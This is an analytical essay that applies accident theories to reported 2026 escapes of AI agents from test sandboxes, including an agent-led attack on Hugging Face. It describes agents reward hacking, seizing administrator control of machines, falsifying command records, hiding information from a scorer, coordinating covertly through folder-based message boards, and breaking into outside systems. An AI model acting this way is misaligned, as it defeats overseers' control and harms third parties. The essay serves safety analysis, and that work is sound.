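Hospitals give a better idea of what happens when an ordinary organisation tries to become highly reliable. According to Roberts, health care's efforts began with anaesthesia, which borrowed ideas from aviation, and interest in high reliability spread during the 2000s. *High Reliability Organisations* (Sujan, 2017) presents lessons from industry that health care might still adopt.

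Genesis Health System, a provider with five hospitals in Iowa, reported that its serious safety events fell to zero over about nine years, during which it changed its management and culture. It counted an event as serious if staff departed from the standard of care and the patient suffered more than minor, temporary harm. The result is encouraging, but the count depends on how staff judged the standard and whether they reported every case. The evidence also comes from one provider with no comparison group, so it doesn't establish that the new practices caused the improvement. Roberts notes that health care as a whole has not achieved uniformly reliable safety.

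Even if the result is sound, a laboratory that began such a nine-year programme today would be testing very different models by the end of it.

There is also disagreement about whether the principles suit AI research at all. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that AI safety researchers should follow aviation and nuclear power in demanding stronger evidence where a failure would be worse. Commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie does not propose a similar target for AI, because researchers lack long accident records and well-defined failure modes, and the systems keep changing. Models may also hide unsafe behaviour during a test, which engineers in other industries rarely face.

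In a small pilot study, Navaie looked for independent checks in ten papers on AI alignment. None cited a replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers and one assessor, the study can't give a precise rate, but it suggests that the habit of checking one another's work, so prominent on the carriers, is uncommon in this research.

Sceptics reply that carriers and hospitals repeat well-understood tasks and find out quickly when something goes wrong. Researchers often don't know in advance what a good result looks like, so they may learn little from a checklist. If managers impose burdensome procedures that don't fit the work, staff may follow them mechanically or learn to skip them.

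This objection is stronger for designing new models than for running tests. An evaluation team starts the same kind of environment thousands of times and knows one outcome it must avoid: an agent acting on outside systems. This work is much closer to running a flight deck than to open-ended research. The main difference is that a carrier crew knows at once when an aircraft goes over the side, while a testing team may not hear about an escape for months. Teams can get faster feedback by staging failures themselves. IANS recommends attacking test environments to find out whether agents can keep probing the defences, reuse credentials or communicate between sessions.

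## The case that organisations drift into such failures

On a third view of accidents, competent organisations drift into them as deadlines, tight budgets and a good record gradually weaken safety. A team that hears of no escapes for months, for example, may conclude that its sandboxes work. Each decision looks sensible to the people who make it and follows the rules, so it is hard to call any one of them a lapse. But the accident isn't inevitable either, because someone could have stopped the drift at many points.

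The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the best-known version of this view in a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

### The rules that NASA followed

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The O-rings, the rubber-like seals in its booster rockets' joints, had let hot gas through. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol had argued against launching in the cold, but NASA went ahead. A presidential commission concluded that managers under pressure had broken rules and kept the dispute from their superiors.

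In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she chose the case as an example of misconduct. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined the three most controversial rule violations and found that NASA's rules had allowed all three. The commission was angry, for instance, that a manager had repeatedly waived a "launch constraint" on the boosters. At NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review before a flight, and a waiver was the signed record of an exception made after that review.

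Vaughan then used NASA's own documents to reconstruct decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, and found the same sequence repeatedly. Engineers discovered O-ring damage after a flight and treated it as a sign of danger. They analysed it, decided the joint could tolerate that much damage, and classed it as an acceptable risk. When the next flight returned safely, the decision became a precedent, and over time they accepted more and more damage. Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from safe practice because nothing bad has followed.

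The warning signs were also hard to read. A damaged joint might be followed by several undamaged ones, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some damage had causes that seemed unlikely to recur. Later, damage became so common that it seemed routine. Senior officials knew about it but relied on the engineers to judge how serious it was. The lowest level of review involved thick packets of charts and day-long arguments, while the top level received two pages and a ten-minute discussion. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was without anyone trying to conceal it.

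The engineers who opposed Challenger's final launch had themselves written the earlier assessments that called the joints safe. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers that the cold made the launch unsafe.

Vaughan's position overlaps with both of the older theories. *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, Allinson's review of her book, quotes her view that the disaster "can justifiably be classed as a normal accident", though Perrow himself excluded *Challenger* from his theory. But after NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, Vaughan concluded in *System Effects* that both accidents were preventable, because the problems had developed over years and given people many chances to step in. She agrees with Perrow that the cause lay in the system, and with the high-reliability school that people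 could have prevented the result.

### Four mechanisms and the AI developers

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) draws four mechanisms from this literature and argues that all four operate in the companies building the most advanced AI.

**The four mechanisms, as Barkett and colleagues describe them**

| Mechanism | How it works | Evidence offered for AI developers |
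|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | People who urge caution have to prove that going ahead is unsafe | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from past success | The absence of a disaster passes for evidence of safety | Good benchmark scores and uneventful releases lower the bar for the next model |
| Structural secrecy | Division of labour and hierarchy keep warnings from people who could act on them | Safety and product teams work apart; safety researchers have resigned in public |
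| Weakened independent oversight | Regulators come to trust the industry instead of checking it | Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

Their example of weakened oversight is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor data. Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old design, which was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and used MCAS to correct the resulting change in handling. The software began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing then gave it more control over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and the regulator's managers overruled its engineers when those engineers raised concerns.

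*Unsafe at any AUC* adds that Boeing pointed to the system's good record in a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in ways that nobody explained to pilots. AISI's decision to allow open internet access was similar, because both organisations kept relying on a safety judgement after the conditions that had justified it no longer held.

For AI developers, the evidence is much thinner than for NASA or Boeing. Barkett and colleagues state that the burden of proof has shifted just as it did at NASA, but three of the four works they cite for this date from 2018 or earlier and so can't show how today's companies make decisions. Barkett and colleagues mention the attack on Hugging Face only in passing and don't trace the decisions that led to it. They cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalized deviance in all five industries it covered. That suggests the process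 is widespread, but it doesn't show how often the process ends in an accident.

They acknowledge these limits, writing that they have no "smoking gun" and that one would also expect resignations and revised safety policies from organisations that are learning under difficult conditions.

The escapes of 2026 fit the theory unevenly. AISI fits best, since it knowingly accepted a risk that then grew. At OpenAI, staff saw some of the warning signs, and *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) traces the missed chances back to late May. Letting the run continue on 27 June also resembles NASA's decisions to keep flying. But it isn't public whether staff had come to regard the agents' message board as normal or didn't understand what it was. Irregular's open connection fits worst, because people can't come to accept a departure from safe practice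 that they haven't noticed, and nobody at Irregular or Anthropic seems to have known that models were getting out.

### When every part works

The engineer Nancy Leveson also believes that organisations drift towards accidents, but she starts from how engineers design systems. Leveson and colleagues reject both older theories. They point out that Perrow's chart puts nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous cell, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining is lower on the chart but has a terrible safety record.

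*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) criticises high-reliability theory for generalising from unusually well-understood work. It contrasts aircraft carriers and air traffic control with the space shuttle, which had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it and more than 3,000 waivers that let it fly with unresolved problems. Test platforms for AI agents are closer to the shuttle, because nobody fully understands how the agents will behave.

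They base their charge that both schools confuse safety with reliability on engineering definitions of the two terms. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses, and it depends on how the components interact. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although every component worked as specified. Its legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers expected. The software's designers had been told that such a signal would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut off the engines too early.

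A sandbox can fail even when each of its parts works as specified. Suppose a sandbox blocks all direct connections to the internet, and a package service fetches any software an agent requests. The block and the service each pass their own tests. But if the service fetches from a site where anyone can post files, an agent can receive material from strangers. Testing the service more thoroughly against its specification would not reveal the problem, because fetching those files is what it was specified to do.

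In OpenAI's case, the flaws that let agents reach the internet through Artifactory count as component failures, but Artifactory was working normally when it stored the agents' first message board.

Leveson's STAMP method treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts first decide which losses to avoid. They then write safety constraints, which are rules about how parts of the system may interact, and assign each one to a controller, which may be a program, a team, a manager or a regulator. They check what feedback each controller receives, and finally look for pressures that could weaken these controls over time.

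For a test platform, one constraint might be that no agent can pass information to an agent in another run. A team would have to be responsible for that constraint and have a way to know whether it held. The people who rebuilt Artifactory at OpenAI in early July lacked that knowledge, so they had no reason to check whether agents could start another message board.

Leveson and colleagues cite an observation that accidents are most likely where two controllers are responsible for the same process, since each may think the other has taken the necessary step. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular over internet access fits this pattern well.

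Leveson and colleagues offer some evidence that pressure to hurry can be self-defeating. In their model of NASA's programme for returning to the Moon, pushing for faster development made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because it caused more rework. Early attention to safety improved both the schedule and the budget. But these results come from a simulation by the method's developers, not from a comparison of real programmes.

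A team using STAMP still has to think of the right constraints, and a rule against communication between runs is easier to think of after 1,200 agents have shared a message board. *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends the method but warns that an analysis is valid only within the boundaries its analysts set, and that people may mistake a detailed analysis for proof of safety. It also leaves open whether the method needs changes for AI systems, which developers train with examples instead of specifying step by step.

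### Hazards that people already knew about

*Unsafe at any AUC*, by Joshua Kroll and three co-authors, argues that people usually knew about the hazards behind famous disasters beforehand, and that social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting. It disputes the idea that these disasters were unforeseeable freak accidents.

One of its examples is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk staff ran a test showing that the bank's bonds would lose value if interest rates rose. They responded by changing an assumption in the risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and a run on its deposits caused it to fail.

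If the claim is right, it damages Perrow's case more than any dispute about coupling does, because normal accidents are supposed to be unforeseeable. But "known" means different things in the two cases. At the bank, the test had identified the danger itself. At NASA, according to Vaughan, everyone knew about the damaged seals but sincerely believed they were safe enough. Only NASA's case is clearly normalization of deviance, and the bank's looks more like a management lapse.

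Warnings also look clearer after an accident. In 1985 a Thiokol engineer, Roger Boisjoly, wrote a memo warning of "catastrophe" if nobody fixed the joints. The commission read it as an alarm. Vaughan found that NASA's staff understood the word as an official label for the effect of a component's failure, and more than 700 shuttle parts carried the same label as the boosters. Judging OpenAI's staff fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts they handled in May and June that came to nothing.

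### Can anyone see drift before the accident?

Vaughan is fairly pessimistic about insiders noticing the drift, because the signs arrive one at a time during ordinary work and insiders have trouble seeing their own culture. She suggests bringing in sociologists and anthropologists to observe an organisation, and replacing them every year before they adopt its assumptions.

Even a lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety. Worried engineers wrote memos about the O-rings, but nobody left a similar record of concern about the foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and eventually destroyed *Columbia*. NASA had expected damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles from the start and budgeted for it as maintenance, so when foam damaged them on the first flight, staff treated it as a repair job. A testing team that thinks of strange agent behaviour as a nuisance could make the same mistake.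 OpenAI may have set such a precedent in 2024 when it called o1-preview's workaround through a host computer "benign", though there is no public evidence that the judgement influenced later decisions.

AI testing also has no mature standard to drift from. As Barkett and colleagues point out, common practice then becomes the standard. A developer can partly solve this by writing down its own limits in advance and counting the exceptions. It could track how many tests run without monitoring, how many alerts staff close without stopping a run, and how long ago anyone last reviewed a decision to allow internet access. Leveson and colleagues call such measures leading indicators, and Marais and Leveson's models of common flaws in safety culture, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, could help a team choose them. A rising count would justify an investigation, but it wouldn't prove that an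 accident was coming, since the shuttle flew successfully for years with thousands of waivers.

Johann Rehberger diagnosed drift in the AI industry before the summer of 2026. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay in which he argued that AI companies were mistaking a lack of successful attacks for good security and letting models take consequential actions because "it worked last time". He was writing about AI products that attackers might manipulate, not about test sandboxes, and the passages Willison quotes don't predict when or where a failure would happen.

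If Perrow is right, the danger depends mainly on how a platform is built, and if the high-reliability school is right, mainly on how people run it. If organisations drift, the danger should also grow during a long period without accidents, as each quiet month makes it easier to relax another rule. Investigators should usually find that milder events of the same kind came first, and that staff saw them and decided they were acceptable. High-reliability researchers worry about complacency too, so the difference is partly one of emphasis. But they put more faith in good habits within the organisation, while Vaughan traces much of the pressure to budgets and goals set outside it. After *Challenger*, NASA strengthened its safety staff, but later budget cuts reversed the improvement.

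Barkett and colleagues suggest that future research could distinguish learning from drift, without waiting for an accident, by examining how AI developers revise their published safety policies. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety and tend to make the rules stricter or more precise. If it is drifting, its revisions should follow competitors' moves and make the rules looser. The evidence could be hard to interpret, because a company might relax a rule in the same month that a rival releases a stronger model and the company's own researchers report reassuring results.

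## The case that the cause lies in how agents are trained

On the fourth view, the main cause of the escapes is what developers have taught their agents to do when a task gets difficult. Unlike a stuck valve in a power plant, an agent will look for gaps in its sandbox if its training has rewarded it for finishing tasks by whatever route works, and it can try thousands of things before its time runs out. Proponents of this view therefore think theories of accidents built around valves, seals and overworked staff miss this cause.

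Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University's engineering school, says in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that AI models pursue an assigned goal by any means available unless someone explicitly trains them not to. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

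### How training can reward cheating

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scores well, but the grader checks only what its designers built it to check. If an agent copies the right answer and the grader doesn't detect the copying, the agent gets the same score as if it had solved the problem itself.

OpenAI gives an example from the training of the models behind the Hugging Face attack. An agent had to recreate a software library it couldn't see, though it could send inputs to the library and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it write files where the library was stored, reached the original program that way, and earned a reward by copying that program into its answer.

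In another task, an agent had to set the time of a post on a practice social media site, but the site's interface had no way to do this. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time directly. This also earned a reward. It is closer to an escape because it taught the agent that when the tools provided don't work, searching the computer for others can earn a reward. OpenAI says it tries to fix such tasks but can't easily catch them all at the scale of its training runs. It also wants agents to find some shortcuts, which makes it hard to distinguish ingenuity from cheating.

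Anthropic tested whether a habit learned in small cheats spreads to larger ones by building a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The agent received a hacking task that it could not complete honestly, and its instructions ruled out exploiting unrelated flaws. It could reach the flag only by going through a package service and then an imitation of Hugging Face. Anthropic made the hacking easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. Eight ordinary Claude models, including Opus 4.8, never attacked. Anthropic had also deliberately trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, and that variant attacked in 38% of runs.

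The ordinary Opus 4.8 took the same test, so the difference very probably comes from the extra training. But Anthropic had set out to produce a model that cheats, so the experiment shows what a large amount of bad training can do and is little evidence of what the usual amount does.

Telling a model not to cheat may not help if training still rewards cheating. Earlier Anthropic research, described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, compared training prompts that strictly warned against reward hacking with prompts that allowed it. The warnings led to far more misalignment of other kinds. The proposed explanation is that a model with permission to cheat doesn't move on from cheating to deception and sabotage.

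### What OpenAI found when it looked back

After the attack, OpenAI searched the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past training and test runs, and found that cheating had risen over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one run behind the persistent research model, agents increasingly probed and exploited parts of their environment that were out of bounds. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at about the same rate overall, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents were not meant to have, rose sharply.

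OpenAI thinks the communication grew out of legitimate training. The company gives some agents a tool for working together on tasks where collaboration helps. Agents without the tool sometimes left notes in shared storage, often just as a memory for themselves. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone, and began using the storage to collaborate.

This would help explain behaviour that plain score-seeking doesn't. Wijk and colleagues found that agents on the message board often took risks that could benefit only other agents. Some agents set up scripts to report on the scorer after the agents themselves had submitted their answers and stopped running. Others volunteered to crash the program they had to attack to find out whether an easier version would load in its place, even though the crash would almost certainly make them fail their own task. Many of the volunteers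 believed they had already spoiled their chances and had little to lose, but one still had a very large budget left when other agents persuaded it to end its run.

All the evidence about training comes from OpenAI, which did the training and designed its searches with hindsight. A rise in the behaviour during a run doesn't show which tasks taught it, and OpenAI doesn't report a comparison run without the flawed tasks. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate this because it was outside their remit. METR has asked AI companies for access that could settle the question, including experiments that leave out part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

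### Unsolvable tasks and an imaginary check

The test gave the agents a reason to use whatever training had taught them. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved despite many attempts. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the distinct tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work longer.

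A better model might solve some of the tasks never solved so far, but ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might have no solution. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argues that testers should retire ExploitGym because it has agents hack but leaves many of them with no honest way to succeed. The reader cites an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw.

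The attack on Hugging Face also depended on the agents' mistaken belief that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a calculated flag. Agents that had seen such a flag called themselves "poisoned" and spent much of their effort hiding that they had seen it.

Another LessWrong commenter argues that the agents' assumption was reasonable, because the public version of ExploitGym does penalise such answers. Either way, the agents were trying to get the score they expected. If they had known how OpenAI actually scored the test, most would probably have submitted the flags they had calculated. OpenAI's measurement would then have been worthless, but the agents would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face.

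### Cheating in controlled tests

Evidence that capable models cheat on hard tasks dates from at least the year before the escapes. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks, about 30%, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set. METR suspected that the gap arose partly because o3 could read the scoring code in the research tasks.

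*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes existing programming tasks, each with automatic tests that check the finished code, and alters the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass is a cheat and nobody has to judge the agent's motives. On one version of the benchmark, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. OpenAI has since replaced both o3 and GPT-5, so these rates describe older models, but the design still works for any model.

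METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, rather than on benchmarks. According to The Decoder, it documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes, invented results and attempts to cover their tracks. Because the report covers four companies, it is hard to blame one company's training. But without the total number of runs, the count doesn't show how often agents do such things.

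Cheating can also spread from agent to agent, though the evidence comes from the message board rather than a controlled test. On the afternoon of 9 July, one of OpenAI's agents posted ready-made code for falsifying the recorded output of a command. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 30 agents had falsified their own records by the end of that day. At least three agents seem to have worked out the trick earlier, but their methods did not spread, possibly because they had not shared them in such a convenient form. Agents also influenced who joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 25 appeared to do so at least partly because of an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 at least partly because they wanted to help their peers.

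The example of other agents also seems to matter, which complicates the case that training is the cause. Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that had used the board, so they could not compare them with agents working alone. A developer that tests agents one at a time could measure a low rate of cheating and still badly misjudge what a thousand connected agents would do.

### Replaying Anthropic's incidents

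Anthropic examined three of its four incidents by resampling. Researchers cut off the transcript of an incident at a chosen moment, changed something the model had seen and let the model continue. By repeating this many times, they could see which changes altered its behaviour.

**What changed the models' behaviour in Anthropic's replays**

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
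| Claude Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | It acted outside the sandbox about as often as before |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A line stating that the target was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's limits in the latest message | It stopped in 90% of replays |
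| Claude Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |
| Internal research model | No change, starting where it had recognised a real company | It backed off within ten actions in 5.5% |
| Internal research model | A way to end a broken task without penalty | It gave up every time within four turns of losing its target |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No change | It acted against the real company in 69% |
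| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | It did so in 23%, nearly always just reading |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | It never did so |

The Mythos 5 results are the best evidence for the training view. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said the systems were real in about 1% of its steps. The model could evidently recognise the real internet, but it read the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic also found that a model's own recent actions could outweigh an instruction within a few turns, and saw this effect in all three incidents.

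The internal research model looks quite different. The test environment had automatically shut down its target after 24 hours, and nobody had given the model a way to stop. When it was given one, it used it. In the January incident, which Anthropic has not yet replayed, the early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It used a command to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness blocked the command. It tried to give up seven more times. A model that repeatedly tries to stop is poor evidence for a drive to win at any cost, although this one did go on to break into someone else's machine.

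Replays are limited because the model starts with a history of bad behaviour that it may continue, and because a Claude model has to simulate the outside world's responses.

Anthropic then searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning and did not find it. Mild forms of this reasoning, such as deciding that a shortcut was technically within the rules, appeared in roughly 2–4% of training episodes and did not become more common during training. OpenAI, by contrast, found that cheating and probing rose, though the two companies measured different things.

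Anthropic now regards one of its training decisions as a mistake. It had built a few practice tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the version without them, which employees found much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the range of variation Anthropic was used to. A later experiment added a wider set of such tasks partway through training and reduced the average score for biased reasoning from 4.1 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale. The release decision fits Vaughan's pattern of a small, defensible step away from caution, so even a fault in training can originate in how an organisation makes decisions.

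### What a rare event means at scale

The training view implies that every run carries some risk, because every agent brings the same habits to its task. Anthropic's first search found six incident runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If each run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one incident in *n* runs would be 1 − (1 − 1/23,500)ⁿ. That is about 35% for 10,000 runs and 99% for 100,000. A large developer would therefore be much more likely to see an escape than a small testing team with equally careful staff.

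However, the runs were not independent. Four of the six used the same scenario and attacked the same company, so the coincidence of names that misled the agent in one run was also present in the other three. If those four count as a single event, the rate falls to three in 141,006, and the chances become about 19% for 10,000 runs and 88% for 100,000.

Even that is too generous, since every incident needed an open connection to the internet. Suppose, for illustration, that one batch of tests in ten has such a fault, and that one run in 2,350 escapes from a faulty batch and none from a sound one. The average is still one in 23,500. But a developer that runs 100,000 tests in a single batch has only a 10% chance of any escape, and should expect about 43 if the batch is faulty. Shared faults mean that fewer batches have escapes, but those that do have more of them. Agents that copy one another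 have a similar effect, and the 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face clearly did not act independently.

The 141,006 runs also include only those in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, and its first search missed the January incident. The rate of one in 23,500 fairly describes what that search found, but it is a poor predictor of the rate in anyone else's tests.

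The same uncertainty applies within a run. The internal research model backed off in 5.5% of ten-action replays. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of backing off, it would have about a 43% chance of doing so within a hundred actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never back off. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

### Habits or circumstances?

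Models put in the same position have behaved differently, which sceptics of the training view can cite as evidence. In Anthropic's simulated version of the misconfigured hacking test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Sonnet 5 in 12%. Rewarding success evidently doesn't make every model behave the same way, so Cappos's rule is too simple. But these results don't rule out training as the cause, because training is the most obvious difference between the models.

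No model ranked the same in every situation, either. Opus 5 declined to take the next step in every replay from the point where Mythos 5 had settled on its malicious package, but it went ahead in almost every replay from the point where the internal research model had turned to its target's neighbours. A model's general tendency to recklessness may therefore predict little about how it behaves in a particular test. The simulated tests are also flawed because a model that decides its surroundings are fake is right. Every severely harmful run in the simulated hacking test involved some belief of that kind.

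Some agents also stopped on their own. Google says that Gemini did so in all three of its cases, and at least one of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. These cases show that training can produce restraint, but they don't show that the restraint is reliable. Anthropic's internal model also seemed to show restraint, but the replays suggested that it had probably stopped by luck.

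A better defence of the models is that people had misinformed them, since the prompts in Irregular's tests said there was no internet access. When questioned during replays, Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it had authority to enter the real company's system. When researchers asked who had granted that authority, it answered every time that nobody had. It had not checked, and a clear notice would have stopped most of the damage. This defence is much weaker for Mythos 5, which kept its false belief despite evidence that other copies of the model could interpret correctly.

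On the whole, the replays suggest that the set-up determined whether a model had an opportunity to escape, and that training strongly influenced what the model did when it had one.

### A new source of complexity

Perrow's theory still holds despite this argument, partly because it also covers active parts of a system, such as human operators. The operators at Three Mile Island had a misleading indicator and interpreted later readings to fit a false picture of the plant. Mythos 5 did much the same after a misleading prompt. But the operators were trying to keep the plant within its limits, whereas an agent may gain by exceeding its own.

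A system accident requires several faults to coincide. If three independent faults each occur on one day in a hundred, all three will occur together on about one day in a million. But if a platform has three weaknesses at the same time, an agent can find them one by one, write down what it has learned and combine them. The danger then depends on how many weaknesses the platform has and how long agents can search, and much less on how often anything breaks. Perrow thought normal accidents were rare, but they might not be on a platform full of persistent agents.

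Training can also give thousands of agents the same bad habit, because they may all run on one model. The model is then much like the shared components that Perrow warned about. Separating the agents' sandboxes would stop them from exchanging messages, but each would still be inclined to try the same tricks.

Still, Perrow traced complexity to a system's basic design, which is hard to change, while developers retrain their models every few months. In Anthropic's simulated sandbox tests, Mythos 5 attempted to cross the boundary in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. If that improvement holds outside a simulation, developers can remove much of the complexity that agents add without rebuilding the platform. The improvement may not last from one model to the next, though, because persistence also makes agents useful. OpenAI calls persistence crucial for solving complex problems and deliberately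 gave its research model more of it.

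## Could the escapes have been foreseen and stopped in time?

Perrow's strict theory fits an escape only if people could neither have foreseen it nor stopped it in time. OpenAI comes close to claiming that nobody could have foreseen the Hugging Face attack, calling it "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. California sued the company in November, alleging in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

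Neither side is neutral, and both treat the attack as a single event. Examining each failure separately makes it easier to judge what people could have foreseen.

### Six failures behind the escapes

**Failures that contributed to the Hugging Face and Irregular escapes**

| Failure | Known hazard or new? | Standard remedy | Who had raised it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: many runs shared one login to the package service | Known | A separate login for each run, with minimal rights | No published warning about this login |
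| OpenAI: the package service connected agents to the internet | Known | A read-only store of approved packages with no route out | An internal team saw forbidden internet access in late May |
| OpenAI: unknown flaws in the package service | Each flaw was new, but the category was known | None for the flaw itself; further barriers behind the service | An OpenAI engineer spoke publicly about similar flaws on 1 July |
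| OpenAI: agents cooperated across runs | The channel was a known hazard; unprompted cooperation was largely new | Separate storage for each run | Some staff saw the message board in late May and on 27 June |
| Irregular: an invented company had a real website | Known | A search before every run | Irregular, whose routine check existed for this reason |
| Irregular: nobody tested the network setting | Known | A request to an outside website before the test | AISI's software documentation covers a similar hazard |

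Any security engineer would have recognized four of the six. OpenAI had identified the general danger, since it designed its network controls partly to prevent "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity". It also removed the shared login from new runs within about a day of discovering the compromised server on 5 July, so the remedy was easy to find and quick to apply. But separate logins would not have prevented the second message board, because agents could create folders without logging in.

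Critics have been hardest on the package service. Jason Keirstead, technology chief of the security company LangGuard AI, told the technology publication The Stack that agents had no need to reach it, because they could have asked a person or another program to fetch packages and put them in a read-only location. He said high-security tests normally sit behind a data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI contractor, made a similar point in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). She used to audit systems in nuclear plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet. Both critics spoke after the attack, but the measures they described long predate it.

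The agents' cooperation is the hardest failure to classify. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described how a program that is supposed to be confined can leak information through anything it shares with another program, even through whether a file is locked. Messages hidden in folder names are a simple example. But work on such channels usually assumes that somebody wrote both programs to communicate. OpenAI's agents had unrelated tasks, and one of them left a note because it guessed that others might exist, so it is hard to blame anyone for leaving this off a checklist in April 2026.

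In one of Irregular's cases, two failures combined, since the company name would have been harmless without the open connection. But anyone who knew about both could have predicted the result, whereas a normal accident, in Perrow's theory, requires an interaction that would surprise even people who understood the parts.

### Warnings before the attack

The engineer in the table is Abhishek Bhardwaj, who gave a talk on agent sandboxes at a conference on 1 July. According to The Stack, he said that models might "try to help you in an overzealous fashion" and take control of the machine they run on. He recommended microVMs, small virtual machines each with its own copy of the operating system's core, so an agent that takes over its sandbox still doesn't control the computer underneath. He said this made escape much harder, but not impossible.

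He was right about the behaviour. On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, and one of them then reached the internet through Artifactory. The Stack concludes that OpenAI had reinforced the sandbox but paid too little attention to a "vulnerable bridge" out of it. By the day of the talk, agents had been running their own code inside Artifactory for two days. OpenAI also seems not to have followed the advice everywhere, because it made microVMs compulsory for all its research sandboxes only on 20 July. However, microVMs would not have closed the route through Artifactory.

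There were also precedents. Booth reports that in April Anthropic disclosed that an internal deployment of its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access, which the company realised after the model emailed one of its researchers. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". On 20 July, the day before it admitted its role in the attack, OpenAI disclosed that it had shut down another internal deployment after a model left its sandbox. According to Fortune (2026), this was the same unreleased model that took part in the attack, and it had escaped during other testing. Neither Booth nor Fortune dates those escapes. If OpenAI knew about them before 7 July, it restarted its hacking tests with a model it knew had escaped before.

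The most direct warning is hard to check because the people who described it spoke anonymously, after the attack. OODA Loop, a security news site, quotes a *Financial Times* report based on more than half a dozen people with knowledge of OpenAI. Some of them said that earlier tests had shown models could escape and attempt real damage, and that OpenAI then received warnings that its way of training models might end in a "breakaway hacking incident". Staff were reportedly unsurprised, though "freaked out". A warning about training would not, however, have led anyone directly to the package service.

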